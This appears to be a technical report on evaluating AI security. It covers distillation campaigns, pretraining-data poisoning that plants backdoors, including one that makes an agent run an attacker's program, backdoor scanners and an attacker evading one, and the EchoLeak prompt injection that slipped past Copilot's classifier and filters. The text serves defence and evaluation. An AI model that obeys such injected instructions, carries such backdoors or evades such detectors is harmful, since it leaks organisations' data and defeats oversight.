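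Outsiders have not checked these figures. Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated some of the attributions, but the counts come from its own logs. It also cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it has a policy interest in how large they appear. The totals depend heavily on the period covered. In a June letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare described, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure of 151 million covers a partly overlapping period. Both figures can be right if the traffic grew quickly, but readers can't verify that from the totals.

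In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI also warned that safeguards are often lost when a competitor copies capabilities through distillation (Taipei Times, 2026). In April, Mahmood (2026) testified to the committee and cited its own earlier conclusion that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create its R1 model from OpenAI's models.

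It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the performance gain as the core question raised by the February accusations. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for this.

### What counts as a successful copy

A copied model can be close to the original in several ways. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on some task, and fidelity, where it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input.

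Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right but fails on ten different images has the same accuracy, yet it agrees with the original on only 80. A copy with perfect fidelity would agree on all 100, including the original's ten mistakes. A competitor who wants a good product cares about accuracy, but an attacker who wants to test an attack on the copy before using it against the original needs fidelity.

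A security target that promised only to resist model extraction would leave the evaluator unable to reach a verdict. The 2024 attack defeated the claim that the hidden size stays secret, for ada and with one dollar, but recovering one layer doesn't violate a claim that nobody can build a working substitute from the model's answers. Even a claim about the last layer needs a number, such as a reconstruction error that no attacker may get below, because any random matrix approximates the layer to some degree.

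An experiment on image classifiers shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested whether hardening a model against images altered to fool it makes the model easier to copy. They hardened classifiers through adversarial training, which adds such slightly altered images to the training data. They then copied both ordinary and hardened classifiers by sending them unrelated images and training a different network on the probabilities they returned. They measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the original gave the same answer, right or wrong.

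For models that read house numbers from street photographs, the results were as follows.

| Queries | Agreement with the ordinary model | Highest agreement with a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 84.8% | 87.4% |

Hardening made copying easier, mainly for attackers with few queries. At 50,000 queries the advantage was small, and one of the eight hardened models was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Copies of hardened models also kept some of the originals' resistance to altered images.

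Suppose the security target limits agreement to 75% after 25,000 queries. The ordinary model passes, but six of the eight hardened models fail. With a limit of 80% they all pass, and at 50,000 queries they all fail under either limit. The claim needs both a threshold and a query budget, and a developer who is free to choose them can choose values that the product meets.

Khaled and colleagues tested one copying method on small image models, so their results are weak evidence about language models. They do show that an evaluator shouldn't rely on an extraction test done before the developer hardened the model against a different threat.

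### Rating the 2024 attack with the general table

The rating below is an illustration, not a laboratory's verdict. It uses the general Common Criteria table to rate an attack by someone who discovers the method without the paper and recovers babbage's last layer. Under the hypothetical security target, no customer should be able to reconstruct that layer with an error below 10⁻³, a twentieth of the error of a random matrix. The team recovered it with an error of 7 × 10⁻⁴, so the attack succeeds.

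| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One to two months to devise and run the attack (an assumption) | 7 |
| Expertise | Expert, since the attacker has to devise a new method | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, since the interface's documentation is enough | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, since any paying customer has access | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard, an ordinary computer | 0 |
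| Total | Enhanced-Basic | 13 |

At AVA_VAN.1 or 2 the weakness would be residual and the service would pass. At AVA_VAN.3 it would fail.

The expertise rating could be too high. Carlini and colleagues report that another team found the same weakness at about the same time, and they class the attack as simple to identify. If a proficient person could have found it within a month, the total would be 7, which is Basic, and the service would fail at every level. With the published paper, a proficient attacker might need less than a week and score 4, at least until the provider changes the interface. Such changes complicate every rating of an online service.

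Cost has no effect on any of these totals, because fees for an online service don't count as equipment. Recovering the layer cost $4 for ada and would cost an estimated $8,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, but both attacks score 13 if the queries fit into the same two months. A hundredfold price increase would make the attack much less attractive without changing its score.

Per-account limits affect the score only through the time an attack takes, which gives odd results. Suppose a provider allows ten queries a second per account, and a proficient attacker who already has the method needs 40 million queries. With one account, the queries take 46 days. An evaluator who counts the days of access, instead of treating access as unlimited, would give 7 points for time, 3 for expertise and 10 for a window of more than a month. The total is 20, which is in the High band. With ten accounts, the attacker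 finishes in under five days and the total falls to 8, which is Basic. The extra accounts add no points because the table counts copies of the product, not accounts, and all ten accounts reach the same service.

Mass copying is harder still to rate, because nobody has said how many exchanges count as success. If the evaluator ignores preparation and treats distillation as work for a proficient person, Alibaba's reported campaign scores 10 for its three-month duration, 3 for expertise and 10 for window of opportunity, a total of 23, which is again High. DeepSeek's reported 14-day campaign in July scores 2, 3 and 4 on the same factors, a total of 9. The larger campaign is rated more difficult only because it lasted longer.

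### Measuring queries and cost instead

An evaluator could report how many queries and how much money an attack needs to reach a stated fidelity. Carlini and colleagues already count both tokens, which determine the price, and queries, which determine the duration because providers limit how many a customer can send in a given time. The results could be presented like the house-number results, as a curve of agreement against queries that shows the agreement reached for a given budget.

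The evaluator would need the developer's help to check the result. Carlini and colleagues could confirm how accurate their copy was only because OpenAI compared it with the real weights. Developers already supply evidence of this kind in Common Criteria evaluations.

Agreement between a copy and the original is harder to define for language models than for classifiers. Two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word, and a model may answer differently the second time. The security target would have to specify the test tasks and how the evaluator compares the answers. Building a trial copy of a large model would also cost far more than copying an image classifier, so a laboratory might have to work with small copies and extrapolate.

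Security evaluations should also measure the effect of an online service's defences outside the model. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure is based on the number of tokens extracted from Claude's written-out reasoning, and the company puts false alarms below 0.1%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic took these measurements itself, on its own platform, and that the copiers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic has also begun to charge for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

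An independent laboratory could test such defences by running a coordinated group of accounts, with the provider's consent but without telling its detection team, and counting the exchanges it completes before the accounts are stopped. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic says it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, two hours would yield up to 250,000 exchanges, more than the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek in February. A new operation would probably start more slowly. Whether two hours is fast enough depends on how many exchanges a useful copy requires, so the security target would have to state that number. The test would also miss a copier who buys the transcripts from somebody else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

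## Data poisoning: 250 documents that planted a backdoor

Data poisoning happens earlier than model extraction, while the developer is still collecting training text, most of it from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an unrealistic amount, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried.

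### The experiment

The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. To test whether dilution weakened the attack, it also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount of clean text. The team trained each of the 24 resulting configurations three times, producing 72 models.

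The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared in the input, which is harmless and easy to measure. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The team could check for this behaviour during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after further training for a specific task.

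To measure success, the team gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is given the text before it, so random text scores high. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack didn't work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset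 the dilution.

The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

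The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiment also doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful behaviour. Anthropic argues that getting any document into the training data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

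### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the two questions about post-training and harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The post-training data was clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change the program at any time.

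The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, and the victim's own request would supply that path. The more successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, with 0.1% of the training text poisoned.

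| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the company-name trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last.

This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish one. At 0.1%, the poison amounts to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the 4-billion-parameter model then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each. Those documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. The 1.4% figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from a single training run and an intermediate dose gave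 a lower rate (0.8%). Still, it suggests that some backdoors need more than 250 documents.

### Getting documents into the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that spending $60 on expired web domains would have given them control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. They also showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before the scheduled snapshot that dataset makers download, leaving moderators too little time to undo the change. They proposed cryptographic hashes and less predictable snapshots as defences.

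Comment sections give attackers more places to insert poisoned text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many poisoned comments would reach a training set. They copied 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in the copies, and ran the copies through the published filters of an open model. They posted nothing on live sites.

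Out of 100,000 pages, about 3,400 have a comment section. The program that extracts plain text keeps the comment on about 2,440 of these. Simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, reduce this to about 700 pages, a language filter to 280 and a quality filter to 130. At this overall rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of these would have a comment section, which is a modest number for automated posting.

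That estimate uses the figure of 250 from an experiment whose documents were much longer than the poisoned comments, which averaged 37.5 words. Gibberish also survived poorly when the developer had a model rewrite the text before training, while about two thirds of planted false claims survived. The number of sites that accept comments from strangers may be lower than it looks, because some have protections that don't show in the archived page.

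Graf and colleagues then trained models on poisoned text that favoured one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text shifted the model's preference by 19 percentage points before post-training and 2.6 points afterwards. Larger models kept less of the effect, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The poison may explain the difference, since Graf's team used 40 question-and-answer pairs for each brand comparison and Hu's used hundreds of thousands of varied documents. An evaluator can't tell from these results whether post-training will remove the effects of poisoning from a given model.

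### Why a penetration test of the finished model is weak

Hu and colleagues found that the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was removed from the test prompts. Their general ability was also normal. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

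An evaluator would therefore have to guess the trigger. If the trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers. At a million prompts a day, trying them all would take 10⁹ days, or about 2.7 million years, and on average the evaluator would find the trigger after half that time.

In practice the search can be shorter, because backdoors often respond to incomplete triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token out of three were enough, an evaluator could try the whole vocabulary in under three hours. If the model needed two, trying every pair would take about 27 years. Other models responded less readily to partial triggers, and an evaluator can't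 know in advance how readily a given model will respond.

Two further problems make the search harder than the calculation implies. The evaluator has to recognise the misbehaviour, which is simple for gibberish but not for code with a subtle security flaw. The right trigger may also fail on a given attempt. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only about one prompt in ten, even with 32 attempts per prompt, so an evaluator who tried the exact string could easily miss the backdoor. Triggers made of ordinary words can be set off by accident. An evaluator who tested the agent in the company's own file system would set off the file-path backdoor, which is a good reason to test in the customer's real environment.

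### What backdoor scanners could detect

Scanners try to avoid guessing by looking for traces the poison leaves in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways, which often makes it reproduce training text. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and tests each one for signs of a trigger. These signs include the model largely ignoring the string when it processes the rest of the prompt, and giving much more predictable answers.

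*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarm. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

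Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work through an ordinary customer interface, and it may miss some types of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. A backdoor planted by a few hundred documents among billions of tokens of pretraining text might leave a fainter trace.

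Triggers that are a topic or situation are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew the bad behaviour, which an evaluator usually would not. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

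Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals and measured which tokens the weight changes affected unusually strongly. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A refined version of the method raised no false alarms on six clean models.

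Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who trained the model to keep the scanner's score low. The attacker escaped detection every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Someone who only plants web pages can't control training this way, so this evasion matters more for models from an untrusted supplier. For poisoned web pages, the bigger problem is that the method needs a clean original for comparison, and if the poison entered during pretraining, the original contains it too.

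Khilar also cites TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, which found that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference models available and degrades significantly on large ones. For a related method, the chance of ranking a random poisoned model above a random clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%.

A detector can also monitor a model in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reported 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms by checking whether the model's answers drifted from their normal meaning. It tested only one backdoored model and left other models and types of backdoor for later work. Such a monitor could protect customers, but it would reveal the backdoor only after someone had used the trigger.

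An evaluator can verify any trigger that a scanner finds, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a large commercial model has no backdoor. The published error rates were measured on much smaller models, and mostly on backdoors with fixed outputs.

### What an evaluator would need instead

The developer could give the evaluator records of the training data's sources and download dates, with a cryptographic hash of each file. The evaluator could then check that the model was trained on the data the developer had screened, much as evaluators now check a product's unique reference.

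An evaluator with access to the training data could search it directly. Documents that are half gibberish should stand out. The plain-prose documents in the 2026 experiment were designed to blend in, but they all contained the same attacker's web address. A search for unfamiliar addresses that many documents tell readers to run programs from might have exposed them. The evaluator could also quickly check the data for a suspected trigger.

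The evaluator would also need to know who can add to the data. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of the same page over time. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues note that developers often get data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Evaluators who already inspect how a developer controls its source code could also inspect how it controls its data.

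In a planted-poison trial, the evaluator tests the developer's filters by adding marked documents to a copy of the raw data, running the copy through the filters and counting how many marked documents survive. The documents shouldn't go onto the live web, and the developer has to discard the copy afterwards. Graf's simulation is a useful model because it gives a survival rate for each stage. If the evaluator planted 1,000 comments and the developer's filters performed like the ones in that study, about 40 would survive. If none survived, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the true survival rate was below about 0.3%, and an attacker would then need more than 80,000 placements to get 250 documents through. The trial should include plain prose as well as gibberish, and the evaluator should be allowed to study the filters and revise the documents, as a real attacker could with published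 filters.

Counting the poisoned documents that survive filtering doesn't show whether they would plant a backdoor. The evaluator could train a small model on them, but the results might not carry over to the product. Model size hardly affected the success of the gibberish backdoor. But the command-running backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, so a test on a small model would have made the danger look minor.

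An evaluator can also test the product without knowing whether its model is poisoned. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does, for example by confining it to an isolated environment or requiring a person to approve risky commands. To test such controls, the evaluator could replace the model with a deliberately backdoored one, use the trigger and check whether the rest of the product stops the command. This is an ordinary penetration test with a clear result, provided the security target claims that the product limits what a misbehaving model can do.

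### Rating the attack with the general table

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from a laboratory. They apply the general Common Criteria table to an attacker who has read the 2025 paper and plants 250 documents so that a trigger phrase makes the model write gibberish. The hypothetical security target states that no outsider can do this. The two columns differ only in whether the evaluator counts the months the attacker waits for the developer to collect the text, train the model and release it.

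| Factor | Attacker's working time only | Including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week, 1 | Over six months, 19 |
| Expertise | Proficient, 3 | Proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, since anyone can publish a web page, 0 | Unlimited, 0 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Total | 4, Basic | 22, High |

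With a total of 4, the model fails at every level. With a total of 22, it fails only at AVA_VAN.5, although waiting takes no skill and the attacker can do other things in the meantime.

The window of opportunity causes a worse problem. The laboratory receives a specific version of the model, and by then nobody can add a document to its training data. Read literally, the window is "none", so the attack counts as not exploitable and the model passes even at AVA_VAN.5. But an attacker who planted a backdoor a year earlier would only have to type the trigger, which scores 0 on every factor, while anyone else would have to search for it and would score 19 for time alone. The table can't represent this difference, because its levels for knowledge of the product concern information that the developer holds, and here the developer doesn't know the trigger either.

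The smartcard method's two phases fit somewhat better, with planting the documents as identification and typing the trigger as exploitation. But the evaluator can't carry out the first phase on the finished model. It would make more sense to include the developer's data collection in the target of evaluation and rate an attack on the next round of collection, when an attacker could plant documents again. The planted-poison trial would then supply the number of documents an attacker has to place. The general table would still need a row for that number, since 6,000 and 600,000 comments get the same score if a program can post either within a week.

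## Prompt injection: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A prompt injection reaches a finished system through text it processes while working, so the attacker does not have to wait, as in data poisoning, for a developer to collect the text and train a model on it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot pass a company's internal information to an outsider. Employees use Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, to summarise their mail or ask about documents. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

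### What one email could obtain

Copilot can read every email and file that the employee using it can open. When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, which can therefore include text from a stranger's email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot. The attacker sends a harmless-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the instructions. It writes sensitive details into its answer in a form that makes the employee's program send them to the attacker while displaying the answer. The employee sees, at most, what looks like a broken image.

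Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a file or follow a link. However, nothing leaks until the victim asks Copilot a question that brings up the email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract any data from Copilot's context, meaning whatever the assistant had gathered at that moment. The attacker couldn't browse the mailbox at will.

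Microsoft had three safeguards against this kind of attack. A classifier checked incoming content for hidden instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a restriction limited the addresses from which the display could load content. The researchers got past the classifier by wording their email as an ordinary business request, and they found gaps in the other two safeguards. One gap involved another Microsoft service, whose addresses the restriction allowed.

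Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that he had already seen leaks of the same type in a dozen products, though in those the victim had to click a link. He expects the same problem in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out.

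*ShadowLeak*, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used the same combination. It also began with an email, which told the assistant to search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have recorded anything.

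### Why the weakness outlasts the repair

On 8 December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that developers may never fully remove this weakness. The article compares it with SQL injection, a much older problem. Programs use the language SQL to give instructions to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL instruction, a visitor can type a command where the site expects a name, and the database may carry it out. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the instruction first and passes the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

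A language model has no equivalent separation, because it reads instructions and other text as one stream. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the CV, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods all impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

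He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to avoid using a language model for the task.

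The argument concerns how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that could separate the two. It also doesn't imply that every injection succeeds. For an evaluator, though, a failed attack is little evidence about the next one, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft repaired EchoLeak by making Copilot strip certain links and images from incoming content, and reportedly let customers stop it from using outside messages in some contexts. These measures block a route for data to leave or keep the email away from the model, but they don't teach the model to distinguish an instruction from a quotation.

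David C describes the remaining danger from prompt injection as a residual risk, but it isn't necessarily a residual vulnerability in the Common Criteria sense. If a layman can, within a day, inject an instruction that makes the product violate its security target, the weakness is exploitable and the product fails evaluation, however well its owner manages the risk. To get a certificate, the developer must change what an injected instruction can do.

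### Designs that limit the damage

David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on the model's judgement, and cites the rule that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to internal files for as long as the email was in its context. This would have prevented EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's offer with the internal budget, which is the sort of task people buy such an assistant for.

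Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the agent's plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A layer outside the model controls how data moves through the program. Each time the program uses a tool, the layer checks where the data came from and whether a policy allows that use. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a report to a colleague, and an email in the inbox tells the agent to send it elsewhere. A suitable policy would refuse an address that came from the email, even if the email had fooled the model.

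The paper contrasts this with sandboxing, which confines a program to a list of permitted services. If the list includes sending mail, an injected instruction can put confidential data into a plausible email and send it. CaMeL can distinguish this email from a legitimate one by the origin of its contents. However, its policies have to be right, and the paper notes that Python's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow, so it suggests a stricter language.

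In EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and the data left when a program displayed its answer. A policy that checks only the agent's explicit tool use would have missed the leak, so displaying an answer has to count as sending data wherever the display can contact an outside server.

Such designs are consistent with the NCSC's argument, since they assume that the model can be misled and place the security boundary outside it. David C himself cites the CaMeL work as one of the first major publications on this approach. Some attacks still get past these designs. If the hidden sentence in a CV merely raises the candidate's score, the agent has used no forbidden tool and moved no confidential data, but the recruiter has a wrong answer.

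To measure how much a restriction reduces an assistant's usefulness, an evaluator would run the same ordinary tasks with and without it and report both completion rates beside the attack results, since an assistant that refuses every task also resists every injection. If a hypothetical agent completed 90 of 100 office tasks without the restriction and 70 with it, buyers would need both numbers to decide whether the protection was worth having. They would also need to know which additional tasks failed, because a rule that blocks outside data will cause the most failures in work that depends on that data.

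US officials list a similar mixture of methods in a request for information about securing AI agents, published in the Federal Register (2026). The methods include established practices such as least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs, and newer ones such as ranking instructions by source and using agent designs that rely on trusted models.

### Repeated tries and public competitions

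Where a product relies on the model to resist prompt injection, the evaluator has to measure how often it does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the former US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), uses "agent hijacking" to mean injections that turn an AI agent against its user. In the institute's January 2025 tests, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated the attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, so trying an attack only once can be misleading.

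These two figures also show why an evaluator can't calculate the effect of repetition from the success rate of a single try. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, two attempts would succeed 1 − 0.43² = 82% of the time, already more than the testers found with repetition. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing while others worked almost at once. The passcode calculation from the Common Methodology doesn't work here, because the odds differ between tasks. The evaluator would have to report each type of attack separately, because an average can hide one that nearly always works.

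An email attacker can easily repeat an injection attempt. If an injected instruction works once in a hundred tries, an attacker who emails 100 employees has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, assuming each employee asks the assistant one relevant question and the tries are independent. Ten attempts in a laboratory would most likely all fail.

Testers also have to keep adding attacks, since a developer can tune a model against a fixed list. Public competitions are one source of new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where people compete for money to break AI agents. The organisers add successful submissions to open benchmarks and live rankings. Later evaluators can replay these submissions against other models to see which ones also work there, but attackers can use them too.

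In the contest's example, a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records, and can adjust each message after seeing the previous answer. EchoLeak's attacker had to write one email in advance and couldn't see how Copilot responded, so a success rate from one setting doesn't carry over to the other. But an attacker with a Copilot subscription could rehearse on a private account before emailing the victim. An evaluation that lets testers see the answers is therefore closer to the real threat than one that hides them.

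CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents research with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies, based on attacks from a large public contest. For certification, such results are more useful as a source of tests than as a judgement of an agent's security, because a customer's agent may have different tools and data access than the agents the organisers set up.

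### What the target of evaluation has to include

The target of evaluation has to be the system with its tools and permissions, because reproducing EchoLeak takes the model, the search that retrieves emails, the filters, the display and the other Microsoft service that the display trusted. If the developer limited the target to the language model, the evaluator would see it turn one text into another, and no data would leave. If the target were Copilot without the program that displays the answers, the leak would happen just outside the target.

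A security target's requirements matter as much as its boundary. Copilot opened only files that the employee was allowed to open, so every permission check gave the right result. EchoLeak would therefore not have violated a security target that required only respect for users' access rights, like the one for the document server in the first example. The target would also need to restrict where information may go, for instance by requiring that no content from outside the organisation can cause internal data to reach anyone who couldn't already read it.

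An evaluator can test that requirement without writing an injection that works on the real model. The evaluator replaces the model with a stand-in that follows every instruction it reads, marks some internal documents, and tries to extract their contents. If an assistant can read mail, shared files and chat messages, and can pass data on through links, images, calendar invitations and drafted emails, there are 3 × 4 = 12 routes to test, plus any combinations of tools. Each route either lets marked data through or doesn't, and repeating the test gives the same result.

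This test fits the methodology much better than a success rate, and its result can remain valid when the model is replaced. The result becomes outdated when the operator adds a tool or a data source, which is easier to notice than a change in the model's behaviour. Naming the certified version is still a problem. In the EchoLeak record, the field for the affected version of Copilot contains only a dash.

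The stand-in provides no evidence about attacks that stay within the permitted routes, such as the manipulated CV. For those, the evaluator has to measure how often the real model follows the injected instructions, and the security target has to specify an acceptable rate. It would be sensible to keep the two claims separate, so that a strong result on reach doesn't make a weak result on behaviour look more credible.

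### A score for EchoLeak

The following rating is an illustration and doesn't come from a laboratory. It applies the general table from Common Criteria (2022) to an attacker who discovers the flaw without help. The hypothetical security target states that no outsider can obtain internal information through the assistant.

| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks to a month to find and combine the gaps (an assumption) | 4 |
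| Expertise | Expert, since the attacker has to devise a new method | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, since an attacker can study the behaviour of a purchased copy | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, since anyone can send an email | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard, an email account and a web server | 0 |
| Total | Enhanced-Basic | 10 |

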